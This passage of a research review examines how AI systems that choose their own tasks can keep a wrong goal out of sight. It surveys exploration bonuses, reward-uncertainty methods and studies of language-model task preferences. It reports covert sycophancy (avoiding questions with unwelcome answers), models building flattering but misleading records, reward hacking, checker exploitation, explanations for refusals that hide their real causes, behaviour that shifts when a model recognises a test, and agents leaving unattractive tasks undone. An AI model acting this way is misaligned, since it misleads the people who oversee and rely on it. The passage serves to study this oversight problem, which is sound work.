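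The standard remedies failed. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. The researchers also tried an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a model for varying its choice of words. At a weight of 0.01 it didn't stop the exploits, and at 0.1 the models produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that varying single words doesn't help much when the better strategy requires following a different route for many moves.

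### Making the reward the thing to explore

A bonus comes closer to the problem if it rewards uncertainty about the goal itself. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on a teacher's choices between pairs of short clips. Three networks with different random starting weights learned to predict the reward from the same choices. The robot then received

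total reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose three such networks score a CoinRun agent that has reached the end wall while the coin lies elsewhere. If two have learned to reward reaching the wall and one has learned to reward getting the coin, they predict 1, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 0.47, so the agent gets a bonus for exploring this situation. If all three have learned to reward reaching the wall, the standard deviation is zero and so is the bonus. The method can therefore expose a wrong goal only if at least one network's prediction differs from the others' in a situation where the wrong goal and the intended one conflict. Because all the networks train on the same evidence, they may all learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal.

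In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the bonus often improved results. With 10,000 comparisons, success at sweeping an object into a target rose from 80% to 100%. However, each result came from only five runs, which often varied widely.

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty about the reward, the robot's movements and long-run value to the planning of simulated robots, and also chose comparisons optimistically. Average success over ten tasks was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without any of these additions. Removing only the uncertainty about the reward lowered success to 75.5%, so that part contributed little by itself. In both papers, a program that had access to the true reward acted as the teacher, and the researchers measured success at the task rather than recovery from a wrong goal.

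### Asking about situations the learner has not reached

In *active reward learning*, a system asks a person questions chosen to help it work out the intended reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that a question is most informative when the candidate rewards strongly disagree about the answer and no answer has a clear majority. The question doesn't have to be about anything the system has done.

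Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent behaviour and ask a user to rate it. The program looked for the imagined sequence of events with the highest value of

usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

A high λ keeps the questions realistic. The program generated four kinds of question. One kind targeted disagreement among reward models and another targeted novelty. A third targeted very high predicted rewards, to catch false positives, and a fourth targeted very low ones, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour.

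In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started from the lower left corner in training, so it rarely came near the trap. Two comparison methods were limited to questions about places the agent had visited. Their reward models wrongly treated moving further up and to the right, past the goal, as good. When the agents then started from the upper right, they never completed the task, and 75% of their runs ended in the trap. When the questions covered imagined positions instead, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe position without the agent visiting any position while the questions were being asked, and the agent then avoided the trap.

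This experiment resembles the problem of self-chosen tasks. The agent's own behaviour kept the place that would have revealed its wrong idea of the goal out of its training, and the wrong idea survived. But the researchers designed the map to produce this effect, and simulated users answered every question according to the true reward. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking for disagreement, because the program used all four kinds of question.

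The imagined situations have to make sense to the person as well. Allowing questions about positions the agent couldn't reach from its usual start was critical on the map, but strictly realistic questions worked best in a car-racing game.

Asking people fewer questions could bring the blind spot back. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) selects questions that help find a good policy, rather than to learn the reward equally well everywhere. This makes sense when people have little time to answer. But if the designers expected the agent to start only from the lower left, the trap would hardly affect which policy was best, and such a method might never select a question about it.

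*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the coin game. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. From these it formed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right side and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at an example image for each.

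| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---:|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The new levels helped even without a reward, because they showed where the two candidates differed. But the researchers supplied those levels, so the agent didn't have to find them. The method is also a company's proprietary algorithm, which makes the result harder for others to check.

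### Why caution can preserve the error

A system that is uncertain about its goal can also respond by avoiding unfamiliar situations. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the reward that designers write down as evidence about what the designers want. Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Rewards that would produce the same behaviour in that environment are therefore about equally plausible, even if they differ elsewhere.

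The researchers' example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. Its designer tests it on a map of dirt and grass and forgets about lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through lava on a new map. The cautious robot considers many rewards that fit the training map, some of which penalise lava, and picks the route with the best worst case:

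chosen route = the route ξ that maximises min over w of R(ξ; w)

Here w ranges over the candidate rewards, and R(ξ; w) is what route ξ would earn under w. In the experiments, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even without a specific sensor for lava. In an early comparison, planning worked best when the robot measured rewards against what it would typically have met in training, which further biases it towards the familiar.

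Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same rule would keep the robot away from a giant pot of gold. Caution and exploration bonuses use the same uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose a familiar task gives a reward of 6 and an unfamiliar one gives either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The unfamiliar task has an average reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Rule | Value of the unfamiliar task | Value of the familiar task | Choice |
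|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average plus standard deviation | 10 | 6 | Unfamiliar |
| Average | 5 | 6 | Familiar |
| Worst case | 0 | 6 | Familiar |

Only the first rule leads the learner to find out how many points the unfamiliar task gives, and following it risks scoring nothing. Asking a person can resolve the conflict. The learner can then pick the unfamiliar task if it gives 10 points and the familiar one otherwise. This averages 8 points, or 7 if asking deducts 1 point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops their approach in that direction.

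Without such questions, a cautious system can go without a failure while its written reward remains wrong. This is safe as long as the system stays cautious and has a familiar alternative. It would become dangerous if designers took the lack of failures as proof that the reward was right and then removed the caution, or sent the robot somewhere with no route around the lava.

### Bonuses in language-model training

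Researchers who add novelty bonuses to language-model training usually build in some caution too, because a model can otherwise earn reward for strange but useless text. *CDE* (2025) caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) pays it only for answers that an automatic checker accepts. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, do the same, after finding that a bonus for every answer made training unstable and rewarded "novel garbage". Leaving aside a penalty for very long answers, their formula is

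total reward = correctness + λ × novelty, if the answer is correct

total reward = correctness, if the answer is wrong

This rule limits what the bonus can do about a wrong goal. As with GRPO, training can only strengthen a success that has already happened, so a model that always picks A on multiple-choice questions would earn no bonus when the answer is C. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the rule gives the model extra reward for finding new ways to exploit the checker.

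The bonus could still help indirectly by making a model's attempts more varied in general, so that a rare success becomes more likely. Punjwani and Goldblum tested two ways of doing this on mathematics problems. In one, they added the bonus directly to DAPO, the training method from the previous section. In the other, separate "explorer" models trained with the bonus, and a student model learned from a selection of their correct answers before continuing without it. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

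| Training | First attempt correct | At least one of 64 attempts correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Separate explorers and student | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly also lowered the model's scores below their starting level on tests of general abilities that the training didn't cover. Using separate explorers avoided this damage and raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. That could give training a success to reinforce on a distinguishing question, though the experiment didn't involve a known wrong goal. The student never receives the explorers' failed answers, so any evidence of a wrong goal in those answers would remain only in the explorers' logs.

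These bonuses reward new answers to questions that someone else chose. An agent that searches for information has more control over what it encounters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave such an agent a small bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. The agent's abilities expanded less than those of one trained only on correct answers. The comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the run after 700 of 1,000 steps. Still, the paper plausibly suggests that the bonus had little to add because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem.

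## What do current language models choose when they can pick?

After training, language models still favour some tasks over others. Researchers measure this as a *revealed preference*, a tendency seen in which tasks a model picks and then performs. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. A wrong goal would stay hidden only if these preferences led the model away from tasks where that goal and the intended one would produce different behaviour.

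Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found one preference that could keep a misunderstood goal hidden. Their 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found that a model's record can greatly overstate its knowledge when the model chooses freely. Neither group started with a model known to have a proxy goal.

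### Picking a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested models from ten providers, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model read two options, wrote A or B on the first line of its answer, and then started the task it had picked. They consider this better evidence than a model's statements about what it likes, because the choice determines what the model has to do next.

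In some trials, the models chose between two versions of the same exercise, one twice as long as the other. In others, they chose between two questions from Quora, or between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off answers to the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

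For the questions and the professional tasks, the researchers turned the choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives every option a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths sets the odds of choosing one over the other. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the chance that a model picks option A when A comes first is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B + α) ÷ 400))

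E_A and E_B are the scores of the two options, and α measures how strongly the model favours whichever option comes first. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a model picks question X over question Y in 90% of trials when X comes first and in 50% when X comes second. The odds of picking X are then 9 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second. That would happen if X were three times as attractive as Y and coming first tripled an option's odds. Without the position effect, the model would pick X 75% of the time.

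This correction matters because the order of the options affected some models' choices more than the tasks did. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. The average effect of order on these tasks was 417 points for models that answered without reasoning first and about 100 points for models that reasoned first.

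A model that tends to pick the first option won't consistently skip any one kind of task if the order is random, but it could skip less routine tasks if a real task list puts routine items at the top.

### Tedious work, musings and real estate

Three of the exercises were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Another three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For each exercise, the researchers estimated how often a model chose the shorter version at different lengths. They averaged the results over the lengths typical of that model and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious.

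This gap was larger in more capable models. It correlated with a general index of ability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance in so small a group.

Tedious tasks aren't necessarily distinguishing tasks, but some errors might only show on long, repetitive ones. Suppose a model has learned to make work look complete rather than to complete it. It might convert the first 40 temperatures in a list correctly and make up the rest. If it picks a list of 40 over a list of 80, the problem doesn't show. Wang and colleagues didn't look for such errors, so this only illustrates how an aversion to tedium could matter.

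The main comparison used 180 real questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements. The researchers added a tenth category, "leisure". They let models write about any topic, then had another model invent 20 questions that might have prompted those texts, including one about what's so special about fungi. Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs, with the two questions in a pair drawn from different categories.

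The leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-scoring categories was typically more than 600 points, enough for the model to choose the higher-scoring one in 97% of direct comparisons.

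The models agreed less about professional tasks than about the question categories. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for professional tasks and 0.79 for question categories, though the models generally preferred professional, scientific and technical services to real estate, retail and finance. If several models had the same proxy goal, their shared preferences in questions could keep the same tasks out of all their records, and comparing those records would not reveal the gap.

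More capable models also had more consistent preferences over questions. They were less likely to choose X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X. For professional tasks, this trend largely disappeared when the researchers left out models that strongly favored options listed in one position.

### Questions with unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues also classified 514 questions by 15 features and estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The table shows four of these effects and how often models would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise equal one at the feature's lowest level.

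| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being the model's pick |
|---|---:|---:|
| An answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The third feature is "uncomfortable truth". An example might be a question from someone who wants to quit a secure job and live off a novel that every publisher has rejected.

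Such questions are distinguishing tasks if training has taught a model to please people instead of being honest and helpful, as its designers wanted. Most questions call for the same answer under both goals. Someone who asks how vaccines work or why a program crashes is pleased by a clear and correct explanation. The would-be novelist may be more pleased by encouragement than by an honest estimate of the chances, so only answers to this kind of question show which goal the model pursues.

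Wang and colleagues call this avoidance *covert sycophancy*. They suggest that training on human ratings first made models flatter their users openly. Today's models flatter less, but the same tendency may persist as a habit of avoiding questions where an honest answer would disappoint the user. This would let a model avoid giving unwelcome answers without saying anything false.

Avoiding uncomfortable questions would make them rarer among a model's answers, but an inspector would probably still see some. Suppose one question in ten is uncomfortable, meaning it has an unwelcome answer, and a model chooses between two questions drawn at random. If it picks the uncomfortable question in 14% of mixed pairs, such questions would make up 3.6% of its answers instead of 10%. An inspector who reads 100 of those answers would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. If the model instead chose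 from nine comfortable questions and one uncomfortable one, the same preference would reduce the share to 1.8% and the inspector's chance to about 84%, assuming the odds between any two questions stay the same on a longer list.

But the experiment doesn't show that the models have a wrong goal, because Wang and colleagues didn't make them answer the questions they avoided and check whether the answers were honest. Avoiding the questions removes evidence of good behaviour if the models would answer honestly when required to, and evidence of a wrong goal if they would answer with comforting falsehoods. The result therefore supports only one step in the argument, that models avoid a kind of question on which pleasing people conflicts with being honest.

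The researchers' claim that a helpful and honest model would have no such aversion seems too strong. Both options in this experiment were test items, so passing over one didn't leave anybody without help. A model might be fully honest with every user and still pick the question where its answer is more likely to do some good. The analysis controls for how much an answer could help, but only through a rough label with three levels.

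The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, so they don't seem to avoid difficult conversations in general. This preference could equally come from a goal of pleasing people, since a distressed person may welcome comfort, or from a goal of being useful where help matters most.

### How reliable are the labels?

The results depend on which questions count as uncomfortable, which the language models decided themselves. All 20 models labelled the questions, and the main analysis used each model's own labels to explain its choices. For uncomfortable truth, two models gave the same label 73% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

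Using a model's own labels makes the result harder to interpret. Something in a question might lead a model both to label it as uncomfortable and to avoid it, even if the truth would not upset the asker. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the label that most models chose. The models still avoided uncomfortable truths, so the finding doesn't depend on each model's own view of the questions. The size of the effect is less certain, because scores from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.64 across all features and models, and some of the largest differences were for uncomfortable truths.

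Wang and colleagues take these differences as support for their claim, because models strongly avoided questions that they themselves considered uncomfortable, even when other models disagreed. This is good evidence about what predicts a model's choices, but weaker evidence about distinguishing tasks, because whether a task is distinguishing depends on how the answer serves the intended goal, not on how the model classifies the question.

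A feature outside the 15 could also explain part of the effect. For example, questions with unwelcome answers may more often require details the asker left out. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may be proxies for other features. A cleaner test would use pairs of nearly identical questions with different honest answers, such as one from a novelist with three publishing offers and one from a novelist with none.

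### Six potions and a surprise test

Molinaro and colleagues studied choices that affect what a learner knows later. In their game, a player brews six potions by putting ingredients in the right order. Four potions need two ingredients and the other two need four. Players can see how many ingredients a potion takes but have to find the recipe by trial and error. A random guess is right 1 time in 12 for a short recipe and 1 time in 24 for a long one.

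The game has three parts:

1. In 12 practice rounds, the game assigns each potion twice.
2. In 144 learning rounds, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe and finds out whether it worked.
3. In a surprise test, the game assigns each of the six potions four times and gives no feedback. It also assigns two new potions whose recipes a player can work out from the others.

The researchers compared 175 people with five language models, which each played 50 times. The people didn't know a test was coming and earned nothing extra for learning recipes. The models played a text version that showed them everything they had tried so far, so forgetting can't explain their results. One model, Centaur, was specially trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

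| Player | Correct in learning | Correct in test on the same six potions | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous potion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% |

GPT-5 had the best record in the learning phase but did poorly in the test. It typically found one recipe that worked and used it repeatedly. In at least half of its games, it succeeded in every learning round and then got about 17% of the test right, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 32B did much the same. People failed more often while learning because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered, and they did better in the test as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as widely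 as people and learned nearly all the recipes.

Someone who saw only GPT-5's learning record would estimate a failure rate of 13%, but the rate was 78% when all six potions were assigned equally often. The record was accurate but misleading, and a longer one would have been just as misleading, because GPT-5 would have kept making the same potion. This is the clearest demonstration so far that when a language model chooses its own tasks, it can build a good record that doesn't reflect how it would do on the tasks it leaves out.

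However, the test exposed missing knowledge, not a wrong goal. When the game assigned GPT-5 a potion it had neglected, GPT-5 didn't know the recipe. It didn't competently make something else, the way a CoinRun agent competently runs past the coin. Practicing the neglected potions could teach it the recipes, because the feedback shows when a recipe is right.

Molinaro and colleagues compare the pattern to *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits an easy way to earn reward, though they note that nothing explicitly encouraged the models to collect successes. But the game let players choose which potions to make, so a player who keeps making the same one isn't clearly doing anything wrong. If the designers had asked players to learn as many recipes as possible, and a model had instead learned to succeed as often as possible, the neglected potions would have been distinguishing tasks. The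 experiment suggests such a model could do very well by its own standard until somebody assigned it the other potions.

### Easy goals and repeated goals

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B clearly favoured easy potions, which need only two ingredients. Four of the six potions are easy, so a player choosing at random would pick one 67% of the time. People picked an easy potion 61% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 93% of the time.

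Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 62% is similar to the human average but has a different cause. In every game, it favoured the first potion on the list and usually stayed with it, even though it almost never found the recipe. It chose easy potions nearly all the time in some games and hardly ever in others, probably depending on whether the first potion was easy. Staying with a failing potion is the opposite of the hot stove effect, in which a learner abandons whatever goes badly, and it leaves a long, visible series of failures.

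Asking the models to reason step by step helped only partly. GPT-5, which the researchers had otherwise run with minimal reasoning, rose to 99% in learning and 32% in the test, but it repeated potions even more often. Qwen3 32B repeated potions less and reached 38% in the test. Telling the models to act like the university students in the original study made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen3 32B.

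The researchers also changed the story from potions to acrobatic moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success in learning then rose from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its previous choice 96% of the time. When they instead used invented words for all the potions and ingredients, GPT-5 again did well in learning and badly in the test, so its narrow choices don't depend on what it associates with potions.

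In a different game, players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and lost their progress if they switched to another animal. People tend to stay with an animal too long after a better option appears. GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro again behaved much like people, though the human results were public and may have been in its training data.

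In these games, some models, but not all, strongly tended to stay with one goal. Whether this tendency hides anything depends on which goal a model stays with. GPT-5's record looked good because it stayed with a potion it could make, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often stayed with one it couldn't make, so its record looked bad from the start.

### Do preferences affect how well a model works?

A preference can distort a record by changing which tasks a model attempts or how well it does them. These effects correspond to the selection probabilities and failure rates in the first section's formula. Slama, Souly and colleagues measured both effects in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), although they studied preferences between possible donation recipients rather than between tasks.

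In one study, five leading models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. Their preferences were stable, and when a simulated user asked where to donate, all five gave advice that closely matched those preferences. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved recipients they ranked lower. The correlation between a recipient's rank and how readily the model answered ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.

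The effect on the quality of work was much smaller. The models answered reading questions for a user who would supposedly donate the prize money to a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better when the money went to recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Longer tasks that required tools showed no effect, but there were too few trials to detect a small one.

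In this study, preferences had more effect on which requests for advice the models answered than on how well they did their work. This combination can make a record misleading. But refusals varied more between models when they had a task to do. On the reading questions, one model refused more often for recipients it disliked, another refused more often for recipients it liked, and two never refused.

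The models' explanations weren't always a reliable guide to why they refused. The models sometimes said that answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that their decision depended on the recipient. If a model turned down distinguishing tasks for one reason and gave another, a log of its explanations could mislead an inspector. Slama and colleagues, who kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, think the results probably reflect associations learned in training, and they don't claim that the models were concealing anything.

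Other studies also find stable choices with limited effects. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. But Wang and colleagues reported that offering models their preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would act in the last round of several games. The predictions and the actions differed most consistently in how much money the models kept for themselves.

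Preferences may predict behaviour better when a model can move freely among tasks. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a virtual space with four rooms for Claude models to explore. One room held messages on topics that matched the model's stated preferences, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model toured all four rooms before choosing among them. The models' stated preferences generally matched where they went, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. The study also tested whether adding costs and rewards changed the models' choices. A similar set-up could test for a hidden wrong goal if one room held tasks that a model with a known proxy goal was sure to fail.

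### What produces the preferences

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found don't follow from what companies train models to do. For instance, companies have no obvious reason to want a model that avoids tedious work, since many customers want to delegate it. But the researchers couldn't compare the models with versions from before the final stages of training, so they can't say when the preferences arose.

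Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism for these choices inside a model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, then looked for a pattern in its internal activity that predicted how much it favoured each task. They found a single direction in that activity that predicted this well, even for kinds of task they hadn't used to find it.

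As the model read two tasks, the researchers then pushed its activity along this direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. The chance that the model picked the first task rose from about 1% when they pushed against it to about 99% when they pushed towards it. Equally strong pushes in a random direction had no effect. Activity along this direction therefore affects which task the model does, rather than only reflecting its choice.

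The preferences also depend on the role a model is playing. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, it favoured quite different tasks, and harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones along the same internal direction, reversing their usual order. Across six such roles, pushing along that direction still changed the chance of picking a task from about 5% to 95% on average. A list of the tasks a model avoids in its ordinary role might therefore be wrong once a user or another program gives it a different role.

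Training on text unrelated to task choice can also shift a model's preferences. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. In one version of these texts, most users wanted to exploit other people. The researchers then gave the models choices like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody.

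The original model clearly preferred helping the user to helping a third party, with a score of 1.57. After training on the articles about exploitative users, its score fell to 0.15, close to no preference. The retrained model also suspected bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests and was somewhat less willing to help with them. Similar training had a less clear effect on the preferences of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. If accounts of how people use AI can change which tasks a model picks, a new round of training could unintentionally change which tasks are missing from its record.

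### Newer models

The potion experiment also tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than the five main models. It played the original version for people through a web page, with a moderate amount of reasoning. It got 27% right in learning and 18% in the test, chose easy potions 93% of the time and repeated its previous choice 84% of the time. Unlike GPT-5, it often stayed with a recipe that didn't work. GPT-5.4 still chose narrowly, but it lacked the good record that had hidden the effects of narrow choice earlier. The web version required the model to read and operate a screen, which may have lowered its scores.

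Anthropic publishes some results on task preferences in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 cover five dimensions: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it gives the model. They don't cover whether an honest answer would be unwelcome, so these measurements wouldn't directly show covert sycophancy. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, also assesses the model's welfare. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this assessment contained few surprises.

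Experiments on free choice may become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor problem for their study, because the models had to do what they chose and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. That argument is weaker for choices involving uncomfortable truths, since a model that suspects its honesty is being tested might avoid the question or pick it to make a good impression.

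cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's own audits of how its models behave. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic gives little indication of how the models' behaviour changed as a result. The audits didn't measure task preferences, but they suggest that what a new model picks in an experiment may differ from what it would pick at work.

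## Can agents that share out work leave the revealing tasks undone?

The models in the previous section chose tasks only for themselves. In a team, a task that one agent passes over can go to another. If the second agent does it well, the user gets a good result, but nobody finds out how the first agent would have handled it. If no agent takes the task, people will notice only if they compare the finished work with everything the team was supposed to do.

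No known experiment has put an agent with a known proxy goal in a team and tracked which tasks it received. Any conclusion about a hidden wrong goal therefore has to be inferred from how teams divide work and what they leave undone.

### How a task reaches an agent

One common arrangement is for a coordinator to assign the tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which a project-manager agent reads the task description and existing code, splits the job into eight parts and gives each part to a coding agent.

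Agents can also claim tasks from a shared list. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system in which the first agent to claim a task gets it and each agent can hold only one unfinished task. Before claiming a task, an agent can see which tasks are open, which agents hold the others and which approaches have already failed.

A learned router picks a model for each request. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a small neural network whose inputs are the request and a setting for how much the user values quality over low cost. It learns from the scores and costs of the models it picks.

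| Arrangement | Task selector | Information behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Coordinator | Task description, existing work |
| Claiming | The agents themselves | Open items, other agents' claims, recorded failures |
| Learned routing | Router | The request, cost, earlier results of the models it picked |

The hot stove effect requires a selector that acts on past results. A router does this by design. Agents that share a task list may do it if the list records failures, and a coordinator can do it only if it has some record of the agents' past results.

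### When a necessary step is unattractive

Agents that choose their own tasks can leave one undone even when they know the whole project depends on it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this *competitive task avoidance* in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In their experiment, a project had three mandatory steps, each with a reward and an estimated time. Three agents spoke in turn for up to five rounds, and each could claim one step or pass. Later speakers saw what earlier ones had done. The project succeeded if each step had exactly one owner by the end of the fifth round.

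The researchers ran three trials in each of six conditions. They varied how attractive the steps were and whether the instructions included an explicit warning that the system would fail if any step was left unassigned.

| Reward per unit of time for the three steps | Explicit warning | Failed trials |
|---|---|---:|
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
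| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

Nine of the 18 trials failed. Each of the three agents could hold only one step, so every failure left at least one step without an owner. An agent may have kept passing, or two agents may have insisted on the same step, but the published trial records don't separate these cases. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two conditions to agents that put off the unattractive steps and hoped others would take them.

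With the warning, agents failed in five of six trials when some steps were very unattractive and in one of six when none were. With so few trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time even if the true failure rates were the same. The instructions also gave the agents a reward-seeking personality, which probably encouraged them to avoid unattractive steps.

Unattractive steps aren't always distinguishing tasks, but agents might neglect distinguishing tasks in the same way if those tasks took longer or earned less. A distinguishing task might earn less, for instance, because an agent with a proxy goal scores badly on it.

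The gap was easy to see in this experiment because the project failed. It would be harder to see in a long list of separate tasks. Suppose 20 tasks arrive each day, two of them distinguishing, and a team of agents has time for 18. If the agents always prefer ordinary tasks, they finish all 18 ordinary ones, and the backlog of distinguishing tasks grows by two a day. Every task they attempt may succeed, and the backlog looks like a shortage of time.

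Penalties for idleness might push agents towards leftover work, though the effect depends on the model. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, one agent fetched goods in a warehouse and another packed them, losing points while it waited. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs, typically to fetch goods itself, while GPT-4o mini kept to its role in all ten. So an agent may leave its assigned task when the scoring favours another one.

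### Does assigning the tasks work better?

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared assigning subtasks to agents in advance with letting the agents claim them while exchanging messages. They tested each arrangement in a separate experiment, where teams of up to five agents worked on three kinds of coding project, each with 20 subtasks.

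| Median result | Assigned in advance | Claimed by agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed compared with a single agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Test failures along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Teams that claimed their own tasks were typically slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work, or started subtasks before the code they depended on was written. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. Letting agents claim tasks helped when one agent was slow, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

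The experiment measured speed and conflicts, not whether agents avoided particular subtasks. The extra test failures could still make a wrong goal harder to find, because an inspector would have more ordinary mistakes to sort through.

Better coordination can remove much of this disadvantage. Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. Two DeLM agents running Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the tasks and took about half as long as Claude Code, which solved 82%. When Claude Code's main agent delegated work to subagents, it solved 80% and took slightly longer than it did alone. When the two DeLM agents couldn't see what each other was doing, they were slower than a single agent because they tended to claim overlapping work. Mao and colleagues used newer models than Mieczkowski and colleagues did and chose tasks for their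 length, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

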